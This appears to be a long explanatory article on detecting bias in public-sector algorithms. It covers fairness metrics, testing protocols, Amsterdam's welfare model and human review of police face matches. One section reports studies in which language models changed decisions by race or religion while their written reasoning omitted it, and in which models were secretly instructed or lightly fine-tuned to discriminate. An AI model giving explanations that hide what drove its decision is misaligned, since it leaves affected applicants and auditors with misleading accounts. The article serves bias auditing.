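| Risk of 10% (released) | 500 | 800 |
| Would not reoffend | 750 | 840 |
| Would not reoffend, but jailed | 300 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 14% |

Nobody in group C fares worse than a person in group D with the same risk. The rates differ only because a larger share of group C is above the threshold.

The false positive rate can even improve when the police treat a group worse. Suppose they start arresting people from group C for minor drug offenses and bring in 500 more, none of whom would reoffend, and the court releases them all. The court still wrongly jails 300 people, but now out of 1,250 who would not reoffend, so the false positive rate falls from 40% to 24%.

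Making the rates equal usually means setting a different threshold for each race. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues proved this in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) for courts that want to prevent as much crime as possible while keeping the rates equal. Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated the thresholds for violent crime in Broward County. If the best single threshold were a 25% risk, equal false positive rates would require about 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (Their text swaps these two figures, which contradicts their explanation.) A white defendant with a 20% risk would go to jail, while a Black defendant with a 30% risk would go free. This poses an obvious legal difficulty, and some of the harm would fall on Black neighborhoods, because victims of violent crime often live in the same community as the offender.

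A court could also equalize the false positive rates by making its predictions worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel gradually reduced a model's ability to distinguish low-risk from high-risk Black defendants. The rates became equal only when the model was barely better than guessing at predicting which Black defendants would reoffend.

They are just as critical of calibration. Suppose the court in the last example gave each person their group's average risk instead of their own, which is 25% for everyone in group C and 16% for everyone in group D. These scores are perfectly calibrated, but the court would now jail all 1,000 people in group C, including the 500 with a risk of only 10%, and nobody in group D. Banks once did something similar by refusing loans to whole neighborhoods.

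### When the base rates are themselves biased

The risk-distribution argument assumes that the model estimates true risk, but a model trained on arrests may not. Chouldechova points out that American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the figures available at the time, which means many people recorded as law-abiding may have reoffended without getting caught.

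The Northside and Southside example shows how badly this can mislead a reviewer. In each district, 200 of 1,000 people reoffend, but police catch 30% of them in Northside and 60% in Southside. Suppose a model flags 100 people in Northside and 200 in Southside, and police are no better at catching reoffenders who have been flagged than those who have not:

| | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
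| Flagged | 100 | 200 |
| Flagged and rearrested | 24 | 48 |
| Precision according to the records | 24% | 24% |
| Flagged and reoffended | 80 | 80 |
| True precision | 80% | 40% |
| False positive rate according to the records | 8% | 17% |
| True false positive rate | 2.5% | 15% |

The true base rates in Northside and Southside are the same, yet an innocent person in Southside is six times as likely to be flagged as one in Northside. The developer could point out that the records show equal precision and base rates of 6% and 12%, which would make a gap in false positive rates unavoidable if the records were accurate.

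Corbett-Davies and Goel accept the point and call label bias "perhaps the most serious obstacle" to fair machine learning, but they argue that its severity varies by crime. For violent offenses, the racial mix of people arrested is close to the mix of offenders that victims describe. In Broward County, they found that police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violence, a gap that may largely reflect a real difference in offending. Drug arrests are a much less reliable measure of offending. The objection to error rates is therefore fairly strong when a model predicts violence and weak when it predicts any new arrest, as the COMPAS score in the original dispute did.

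Unequal error rates are better evidence of a fault when there is no reason to expect the task to be harder for one group. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, give speech recognition and face analysis as examples. If software mistranscribes one group's speech twice as often, a higher base rate cannot explain the gap. With risk scores, a gap in error rates is a reason to look further, starting with the labels and the threshold. The selection rate is useful here because it does not depend on the labels, though it cannot show whether a difference is justified.

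### How a small group can hide a real gap

All these measures are estimates, and estimates from a few people are unreliable. Suppose a system wrongly flags 10% of innocent people in a large group and 20% in a small one, and the reviewer's sample has only 30 innocent people from the small group. If the small group's rate were also 10%, the reviewer would expect about three false flags and would see seven or more less than 3% of the time. The reviewer therefore decides to report a problem only if there are at least seven. With the true rate of 20%, that will happen only 39% of the time, so the reviewer will usually miss the doubled error rate.

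To have an 80% chance of finding this gap, the reviewer would need roughly 90 people from the small group who don't reoffend, because only they count towards the false positive rate. If 40% of the group reoffends, the reviewer would need a sample of about 150 people from that group.

Real data are often thinner than this. *Binary Choice under Asymmetric Loss in a Data-Rich Environment* (2020) describes a version of the Broward County records with 5,751 Black defendants but only 52 Asian and 30 Native American ones. ProPublica estimated how race affected the odds of a higher COMPAS score among people with similar records. The odds for Black defendants were 1.6 times those for white defendants, a statistically significant difference. The estimate for Native American defendants was four times the odds for white defendants, but the margin of error ran from slightly below those odds to 18 times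 as high. A report that listed only statistically significant gaps would have left out what may have been the largest one.

Errors are also most likely for small groups. Suresh and Guttag note that a model tends to be less reliable for a group that makes up only 5% of the population, even if the training data represent that group in proportion. Splitting the results further, for example into Native American women under 25, may reveal a problem that the averages conceal, but it leaves fewer people in each category. A reviewer can enlarge the sample by combining records from several years or from several offices that use the same model. If the sample is still too small, the report should give the range of error rates that fit the data, so that readers don't mistake a failure to find a gap for evidence that the groups are treated alike.

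## Testing a system before it is used on people

Tests before use can find an improper bias while the system has harmed nobody. No single test finds every kind of bias. The order below puts first the tests that later ones depend on:

| Test | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ask what the label measures | Bias inherited from officials' records | Misreading of data |
| Check who is missing from the data | Groups with too few examples, and training cases unlike the real ones | Wrong labels on the people who are there |
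| Measure errors by group | Unequal error, whatever its cause | Bias in the labels that serve as the answer key |
| Run paired tests | Unequal treatment because of a trait | Harm through proxies, and errors that affect everyone alike |
| Run the prompt on expert-marked cases | Misapplied or vague instructions | Prejudices the experts share |

### How to run each test

A reviewer writes one sentence stating what the label records and who recorded it. For Amsterdam's welfare model, the sentence would be "a caseworker thought the application deserved investigation". The reviewer can then remove the names from 200 old files and give each file to two caseworkers who have never seen it. If the caseworkers agree on only 130 files, the label is largely a matter of opinion, and any later test that uses it as an answer key will have the same weakness. High agreement is better, but the caseworkers could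 still share a prejudice.

The office compares each group's share of the training cases with its share of the people the system will screen to find out who is missing. It should also compare base rates and look for unrecorded outcomes, such as fraud among claimants who were never investigated. A small random sample of investigations can fill that gap, but it intrudes on people under no suspicion. Ceccon and colleagues found that biased labels combined with proxies did more damage than leaving people out of the data, and they propose a "Data Bias Profile" that documents all three problems together.

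Error rates by group mean little unless the test uses the same kind of inputs and the same threshold that officials will use. British police face search software had similar error rates across groups at one threshold and very different ones at another. With a language model, the whole prompt has to be realistic, because details about an employer can bring out a bias. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* found that three leading commercial models of 2025 favored Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points when the prompt described Meta and its culture. Written warnings against discrimination did not prevent this kind of bias. The gap disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, but returned when the prompt included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

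A system doesn't need equal rates across groups to pass this test, since equalizing them can harm both groups. In an example from Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, a clinic could miss the same share of diabetic patients in each group only by screening some white patients who don't need it and skipping some Asian patients who do.

A paired test changes one trait in an input and compares the results, as researchers have long done by sending employers matched résumés. If the pair differs in nothing else, a systematic change in the results must come from the trait. Writing such pairs is hard, because a name can suggest class as well as ethnicity. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used one language model to write the pairs and another to check them for unintended differences, and the check removed 42% of the traits planned for testing. Each version also needs a proper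 counterpart, which the police dispatch audit lacked when it compared "Black man" with no description.

The last test is to run the finished prompt on cases that experienced staff have already marked. Running several wordings of the prompt shows whether a synonym changes the answers, which would suggest that the terms are too vague. Irrelevant cases show whether the model forces everything into a category, and ambiguous cases show whether it answers "Unclear" when it should.

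### A worked protocol

Suppose a city office wants a language model to pick out urgent complaints about the police, such as those about an injury or a continuing threat. The model can answer "Urgent", "Ordinary" or "Unclear". The office will run the model three times on each complaint and take the majority answer, so the test does the same.

1. Before running anything, the office writes down the results that would stop deployment.
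2. Two investigators independently mark 500 complaints and settle any disagreements with a colleague. The set has 200 urgent and 200 ordinary complaints, 50 irrelevant messages, such as questions about parking, and 50 ambiguous ones, such as letters with a page missing. The office runs the prompt on all 500 in three wordings.
3. The office takes another 2,000 past complaints, removes identifying details, and writes two versions of each for every trait. The versions have a Black or a white name, a woman or a man, a stop on the way to a mosque or a church, and African American English or standard English. A control pair uses two white men's names.
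4. With five comparisons, two versions and three runs, this makes 60,000 runs. The unit of analysis is the complaint, since repeated runs of one complaint are not independent evidence.
5. For each comparison, the office counts the complaints where only the first version came out urgent (*b*) and those where only the second did (*c*). With *n* complaints:

gap = (b − c) ÷ n

95% range ≈ gap ± 1.96 × √(b + c) ÷ n

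Deployment stops if, in any wording, the model misses more than 10 of the 200 urgent complaints, marks more than 2 of the 50 irrelevant messages as urgent, or gives a firm answer to more than 5 of the 50 ambiguous ones. It also stops if the 95% range for any trait extends beyond two percentage points in either direction. The paired tests might produce these results:

| Comparison | Only first urgent | Only second urgent | Gap (points) | 95% range | Result |
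|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two white men's names | 47 | 49 | −0.1 | −1.1 to +0.9 | Control |
| Woman / man | 48 | 52 | −0.2 | −1.2 to +0.8 | Pass |
| Black / white name | 55 | 45 | +0.5 | −0.5 to +1.5 | Pass |
| Mosque / church | 30 | 90 | −3.0 | −4.1 to −1.9 | Stop |
| African American / standard English | 50 | 80 | −1.5 | −2.6 to −0.4 | Stop |

The dialect comparison fails even though its estimated gap is under two points, because the true gap could be as large as 2.6 points. A rule that stopped deployment only for a statistically significant gap would reward careless testing. With 50 complaints, hardly any gap would be significant, so almost every system would pass.

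In the control pair, swapping one white man's name for another changed 96 of 2,000 answers. Swapping between women's and men's names changed 100, which is so close to the control that it is not a sign of gender bias. Changes like these are still a problem, because nearly 5% of complainants would get a different answer under a different name.

The limits are policy choices. If Muslims make 1,000 complaints a year, a two-point gap would leave about 20 of those complaints in the slow queue because of the complainant's religion, and the city might reasonably demand a stricter limit. Ten misses in 200 are consistent with a true miss rate from about 2% to 9%, so an office that could not tolerate 9% would need more cases. After a failure, the office should test the revised prompt on fresh complaints. Otherwise the prompt may work only on the 2,000 complaints used to adjust it.

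### Amsterdam's welfare model

Few agencies have tested a model as thoroughly as Amsterdam tested Smart Check, its system for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias.

Amsterdam trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). It then ran the model on about a year of recent applications, and investigators rechecked the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model:

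| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The first three rows show a bias against foreigners, and the last row shows a bias against the Dutch. The city chose the second row as its measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as Western ones. The city also measured bias in its caseworkers' decisions, which agencies rarely do, and found they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women.

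To correct the model, the data scientists gave more weight in training to Western applicants who had deserved investigation and non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the opposite cases. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. Internal tests also suggested a 20% improvement in accuracy, and before the pilot the city wrote in the Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. But the city had not checked how the model treated parents. Lighthouse Reports found that the model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that the correction widened this gap.

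In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model. The bias reversed, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model also flagged more people than intended without getting better at finding the people it should flag.

Lighthouse Reports could explain the extra flags by a threshold that was too low, but found the reversed bias harder to explain. One possible reason is that the test data, like the training cases, contained far too many people who deserved investigation. The figures in the table imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch applicants did. Chance may also have contributed. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, the difference would be 22%, but chance alone would produce a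 difference at least that large about 15% of the time. The true counts may be higher or lower.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He and others wanted about a year more to test and refine it, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the project. He said a pilot whose algorithm contained "enormous bias" would have been very difficult to justify. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

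The model's defenders point out that the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said in the Pulitzer Center investigation that going back was also a decision. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials. That is a fair question, but the 2023 pilot may not show whether the model or the caseworkers were more biased. Published accounts conflict on whether caseworkers screened the same applications as the model, and if they did not, the two cannot be compared. The city has repeatedly postponed its promised report on human bias.

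Critics had objected before the pilot began. The Participation Council, a committee that includes benefit recipients, persuaded the city to drop age and several other variables, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment. It wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so screening everyone with an algorithm was "disproportionate". Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that correcting for nationality could leave migrant women worse off, and that correcting for them could leave those in certain postcodes worse off. No finite list of checks can rule out this problem, and the result for parents supports his concern. His deeper objection, which no bias test addresses, was to judging people by predictions from other people's past behavior.

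The pilot served its purpose as a trial because the city looked for failures and acted on them. But the pilot also wrongly flagged real applicants, some of whom may have gone through intrusive investigations.

### Does a model's explanation reveal its bias?

Many language models can write out their reasoning before they answer. A model may be biased even if that reasoning never mentions race or religion, so searching for such mentions is not enough to clear it.

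The hiring study that used Meta's description compared decisions on résumés that differed only in the candidate's race or gender. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. The decision changed for 63 résumés, and the model's reasoning did not acknowledge race or gender in any of those cases.

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for such unstated influences systematically, in seven models and three tasks: hiring, loans and university admissions. A language model read 30 inputs from each task and proposed traits that might affect the decisions. The researchers made paired versions of 766 to 2,500 inputs per trait and compared the decisions that changed in each direction, as in the complaints protocol. Because testing many traits produces false alarms, they divided the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of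 traits. They counted an influence as unstated if the model cited it as a reason in at most 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

Tests of seven models found unstated biases of roughly 2 to 6 percentage points. In hiring, five of the models favored women and five favored applicants with Black-sounding names. Some models also favored loan applicants who wrote formally or in fluent English, which matters for an office that receives letters from immigrants. In two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, Claude Sonnet 4 treated the applicant's debt as insurmountable in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

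To check the method, the researchers gave a model secret instructions to be biased. The method caught 85% of these biases. All seven models now have successors, and the percentages may not apply to the newer models.

Reasoning that does mention a trait can also mislead. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned applicants' demographics far more often than the other models, sometimes to call them irrelevant to the loan. An auditor who counted mentions would have ranked it the most biased model, when it may only have been the most verbose. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), most models that gave opposite answers to the same question wrote largely similar reasoning both times.

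Some evidence favors written reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment in which models trained to reason disclosed the real influences on their answers substantially more often than ordinary models, though the experiment tested only hints about which answer the user preferred. Reasoning can also expose ordinary mistakes, such as reading a yearly income as a monthly one. A reviewer should therefore investigate any reason that looks improper, but should not treat the absence of one as evidence of fairness. Changing the trait and running the case again is a much better test.

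### Finding and reducing bias inside a model

Researchers with access to a model's internal calculations can look for bias that its answers don't show. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. If the activations differ consistently between applications with typically Black and typically white names, they contain information about race, though that information may not affect the decision.

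*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.27% of applicants with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Only 22 pairs got different decisions, 12 favoring the white name and 10 the Black name, so the model easily passed the paired test. Yet the average difference in activations between the paired applications grew through most of the model's layers before almost vanishing in the last.

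To test whether this difference could affect decisions, the researchers scaled it and added it to the model's activations for 32 approved applicants with white names. At the strongest setting, in the middle layers, almost all the approvals became refusals. Subtracting it for refused applicants with Black names changed few decisions. Differences between two names of the same race had much less effect, so the model was not just responding to any change of name. In another model, Qwen2.5, decisions changed most easily for applicants with Black names.

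The added signal was up to 40 times its natural size. At its natural size, about 1% of the activations, the decisions came out equal, so these results don't mean that the model was secretly refusing Black applicants. The practical danger is that something else might make the signal affect decisions. The researchers showed that prompts with no explicit instruction to discriminate by race, and very small amounts of further training, could make the same model favor white names.

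Others have tried to remove such signals. The hiring study found the direction in the activations that separates Black from white names, or men from women, and moved every applicant to the midpoint:

v′ = v − (v · u − m)u

Here *v* is the list of activations, *u* is the direction (with length 1), *v · u* is the applicant's position along it, and *m* is the midpoint. If *v* has two numbers, *u* = (1, 0) and *m* = 2, then applicants at (5, 3) and (−1, 3) both move to (2, 3). Their race no longer distinguishes them along that direction, and the second number is unchanged.

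In four open models, editing activations cut racial and gender gaps of up to 11 points to below 2.5, and usually below 1. It also worked when a résumé signaled race by mentioning a historically Black college rather than through a name, which deleting names would not have fixed. However, it lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points. Telling a model to ignore a trait is less reliable. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models given Japanese résumés still favored women when instructed to disregard name and gender. But an agency that rents a commercial model usually cannot edit its activations, and the study of activation editing covered only Black and white people and only men and women.

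Tools that read activations may also be less informative than they appear. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested three such tools on cases where they had already measured how an edit to the prompt changed a model's behavior. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a piece of computer code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables. They asked another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether such edits would matter. The tools did not improve its predictions, although the same kinds of tools had helped earlier studies find behavior that researchers had planted. These cases were not specifically about demographic bias, but Tripathy and Buckmann found that one of the three tools, a sparse autoencoder, did not pick out any feature related to race. An office that can change an input and run it again has little reason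 to rely on these tools instead.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

When a model fails a test, the benefits office may be able to reduce the bias without losing accuracy. Suppose the office trains its fraud model 20 times on the same data, changing only the random numbers that training starts from. All 20 versions catch about 40 of the 50 people committing fraud, but one wrongly flags 57 honest immigrants and another only 35. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) uses the term "multiplicity" for the existence of many equally accurate models, and concludes that making a model fairer does not always make it less accurate.

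Where disparate impact cases can still be brought, an employer may prove a business need for a screening tool, and the person suing must then show that a less discriminatory alternative would meet that need (*Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, 2025). Outsiders seldom have the model or its training data, so they can rarely build an alternative. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) describes a proposal to make the firm search for one instead, on the ground that it cannot call a harmful model necessary when it could easily find an equally accurate and fairer one.

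A search for a less discriminatory model can reasonably stop, because each additional model is less likely to be the fairest so far. If a firm has trained *n* models independently, the chance that the next will be the fairest is 1 in *n* + 1, ignoring ties. After 99 models, it is 1%. This calculation doesn't show how much fairer the next model might be. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) offers a stopping rule that estimates, with high confidence, the most that further retraining could gain.

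When an office tests 20 models on one set of cases, the fairest model's result may be partly due to chance, so the office should confirm it on new cases. Retraining doesn't remove any bias in the labels, so changing the label may help more than training more models. An office that uses a language model can run the same kind of search by comparing models and prompts.

### Does passing these tests show that a system is safe?

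An official whose tests find little bias may conclude that the system is safe to use. The best argument for this view is that the alternative is usually a person nobody has tested. A model that treats 2,000 pairs of complaints almost identically has met a standard that few offices apply to their staff.

A test result holds only for the conditions tested. Amsterdam's corrected model passed on old applications but failed on new ones. The hiring models that passed with a short prompt failed when the prompt was realistic. A change in wording alone can make a model that passed start favoring white names, so an office has to test again whenever it edits its prompt or receives a new version of the model.

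The tests also can't show whether a system's purpose is acceptable. A model that accurately found every grant about Black history for DOGE would have done well on expert-marked cases, but canceling those grants would still have been unconstitutional. Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* reports a related conclusion from Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist who studied fairness methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. The methods can measure how many more men than women a system selects, but they can't establish whether the difference is justified, whom to compare, or what it does to the women who lose out.

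Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) calls for a ban on risk profiling in law enforcement, migration and social security. It argues that no data or technical correction can make such profiling neutral, because the state chooses whom to suspect and then judges people by their resemblance to past offenders. The argument is strong against models like Smart Check, whose labels were caseworkers' suspicions. It is weaker where the label reliably records what people did, as with missed court dates in New York. It does not apply to software that checks one person's stated income against a legal limit. A ban would also leave decisions to officials who also judge people by their resemblance to past offenders, usually without recording it.

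Weerts is partly sympathetic to Amnesty's position but thinks profiling could be acceptable in some cases "if you really do it right". Doing it right is expensive, and Weerts suggests that the money might be better spent on preventing fraud. If an office goes ahead and its system passes the tests, the office can truthfully say only that it found no gap larger than its limit for the traits, prompt, threshold and kinds of cases it tested. That may justify a small trial, provided someone has the authority to stop it, as Groot Wassink did in Amsterdam.

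## Human review of individual results

Even a well-tested system makes some mistakes, and officials usually defend its use by saying that a person checks each result before anyone acts on it. The UK Home Office made this argument in December 2025, when it published the National Physical Laboratory's test of the police face-search software. The software had returned more false matches for Asian and Black faces, but the Home Office wrote that police were confident their "established training, processes and operational practices protect the public from the identified bias".

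For a human check to protect people in this way, four things must be true:

1. The reviewer notices when the system is wrong.
2. The reviewer is less biased than the system, or at least doesn't take over its bias.
3. The reviewer has the time to check a result and the authority to overrule it.
4. The reviewer has evidence that did not come from the system.

### Do reviewers notice errors?

Checking a list of faces is hard because the software has already picked out the people who most resemble the suspect. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested students on lists that a passport system had drawn from its database. The students made errors on more than half of the adult faces, and passport officers who used the system daily did no better. Specialist facial examiners beat both groups by 20 percentage points, so some people can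 do this well, but practice on the job is evidently not enough.

Knowing someone else's answer also changes people's judgment. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin asked 376 volunteers to rate the similarity of pairs of faces. Some first learned that a computer or another person had judged the faces to belong to the same person or to different people, and this shifted their ratings by a full step on the scale. They could tell matching pairs from non-matching ones just as well, but needed less resemblance to call a pair a match if they had been told it was one.

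Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's result without checking it or despite other evidence. In this experiment, a human verdict had the same effect as a computer's. This matters for British police searches, where a trained operator confirms a match before an investigating officer looks at it. Suppose each of them, judging alone, would wrongly accept 20% of false matches. Out of 1,000 false matches, 200 would get past the operator, and 40 of those would get past an investigator who judged independently. If the investigator instead accepted 60% because the operator had approved them, 120 would get past both. Even 40 is optimistic, because the second person is likely to be fooled by the same faces as the first.

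People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. If an office buys a more accurate system, its staff may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

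Bias is even harder to notice because it usually shows up only across many cases. In the invented benefits office, the screen flagged honest immigrants six times as often as other honest claimants. A caseworker who opens one of those files sees that the claimant has moved house, but not how many other immigrants the screen has flagged for the same reason. The caseworker might clear the claimant without ever suspecting that the screen is biased.

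### Are reviewers less biased than the system?

Reviewers who are fair on their own may become unfair when they get biased advice. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose between job candidates in 1,526 scenarios. The researchers matched the résumés for quality and used names and group memberships to signal whether a candidate was white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. People who had no AI advice, or advice without a racial preference, chose candidates from all the groups at equal rates. When the simulated AI favored one group, people chose its candidates up to 90% of the time. The advice could sway people even when they considered it poor or unimportant.

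The experiment is somewhat unfair to the reviewers. The candidates were equally good, so no single recommendation was a mistake, and the participants had no job or reputation at stake. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2025) answered part of this objection by testing about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany. They made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a generic system that discriminated or one that the researchers had programmed to be fair. The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Those who received fair advice made choices with less gender bias, but their own prejudices still affected the results. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

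People have a bias in recognising faces much like the one in older software. *Thirty Years of Investigating the Own-Race Bias in Memory for Faces* (Meissner and Brigham, 2001) combined decades of experiments, in which participants were 1.56 times as likely to wrongly "recognise" a new face from another race as one from their own. Most of these experiments tested memory, and an officer comparing two photographs on a screen has an easier task. But if most officers in a force are white, their checks may be weakest for the people the software most often mismatches.

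The best evidence that reviewers can reduce bias comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, a serious intrusion into family life. A model gives them a risk score, which they may disregard. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the screeners' decisions with those the model would have made alone. The gap between the shares of Black and white children whose families would be investigated was 20 percentage points for the model and 9 points for the screeners. The screeners said they considered the whole situation and allowed for information the model did not have.

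Letting people overrule a risk tool reduced a racial gap in Pennsylvania but widened one in Kentucky. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail, and recommended release without a cash payment for people at low or moderate risk. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that judges were more likely to overrule this recommendation for Black moderate-risk defendants than for similar white defendants.

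### Time and authority to overrule

A reviewer who finds a mistake must be able to correct it. When the acting chairman of the National Endowment for the Humanities objected to some of the grants marked for cancellation, DOGE's staff overruled him. The court found no sign that anyone had meaningfully reviewed ChatGPT's answers.

In Allegheny County, the screeners did use their authority to override recommendations. For a time, a technical fault gave them wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used recalculated scores to show that screeners had been less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Nobody had told them about the fault, but they had the caller's account and the family's records, and could see when a score did not fit.

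In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022), Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues found that people relied less on an AI's wrong answers when they had longer to think. This is a reason to give reviewers fewer cases, although most offices buy the software to process more.

Reviewers with the authority to overrule an algorithm do not necessarily have good judgment about when to do so. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release defendants before trial. When they overruled it, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most of these did no better than if they had overruled it at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

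Judges did better in a field experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the court decided at random which cases would come with a risk assessment. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, found that the recommendations did not significantly improve judges' decisions about cash bail, but that following the algorithm without a judge would have led to worse decisions. The two studies covered different courts and algorithms, so their results need not conflict. Together they are evidence against any general rule that human overrides make a system safer or less accurate, so an agency has to find out how its own reviewers perform.

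A reviewer may also ignore a system altogether. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson (2018) found that Kentucky's risk assessment law led to only a small rise in releases, and that the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Ignoring the system protects defendants from its errors but not from the judges' own.

### What inspectors found in British police forces

The Home Office says that after a face search, a trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer reviews the match, and the police look for other evidence before they act. Officers must treat a match as intelligence to guide their investigation, not as evidence against anyone. Because of the bias in the software, the Home Office asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, to examine how the searches worked in practice.

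The inspectorate published its report in November 2026. According to the passages that Bot Mutiny quotes, some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some did not always look for enough corroboration before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the results that they took inappropriate action. The inspectors warned that innocent people could be misidentified or arrested.

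These findings contradict the Home Office's statement that nobody makes decisions "solely on the basis of the potential matches". The department was describing the rules, which some investigators did not know. Police had reissued the training and guidance by December 2025, before the inspection was due to begin, so reissuing them was not enough.

Inspectors found that officers were submitting blurred pictures, which make both the software and the human check less reliable. An operator who reviews a match compares the candidate's photograph with the same blurred picture, so if that picture lacks the detail to distinguish two people, a second and third reviewer will not be able to distinguish them either.

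The report does not show that most checks fail. "Some investigators" could mean a few or many. Ben Russell, who leads on face recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, said police remained committed to the "ethical, proportionate and responsible use" of the technology. But a small failure rate could still affect many people. According to CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, the inspectorate reported 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them returned at least one possible match. That is about 215,600 searches with results to check, or 590 a day. If officers acted on a match without proper checks in 1% of those searches, it would happen more than 2,000 times a year.

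Nobody can replace that invented 1% with a real figure, because forces did not always record these searches. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch pointed out that a person could become a suspect without ever learning why. Supervisors have the same difficulty, because they cannot review a check that left no record.

Scottish figures suggest that reviewers need to reject far more possible matches than they accept. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted 81 positive matches from 4,006 searches, or 2%, and reported that Police Scotland had no specific policy on facial search. If confirmed matches were as rare in the rest of the UK, only about one in 37 searches that returned a face would have found the right person. The comparison is rough because the Scottish total includes searches of a database of child abuse images, and police may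 have confirmed some matches without recording them.

### Three arrests in the United States

As of March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a mistaken face match. It calls such errors "as much human as machine". In each of the three cases below, at least one person looked at the match before the arrest.

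Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop and held him for about 30 hours. State police software had matched a dim picture from the shop's security video to Williams's old driving license photograph. Detectives put the photograph in a lineup and showed it to a security contractor, who picked Williams. The contractor had seen the thief only in the same video, so the lineup repeated the software's comparison and added no separate evidence. Showing the photographs to someone who had been in the shop would have been a better test.

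James Craig, the police chief at the time, blamed sloppy detective work. He estimated that the software would misidentify people about 96% of the time if police used it alone, and gave this as a reason to have detectives check the results. It is a good reason, but it also means that nearly all the protection against misidentification comes from the detectives. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit agreed that its officers may not arrest anyone based solely on a match, or on a match followed directly by a lineup.

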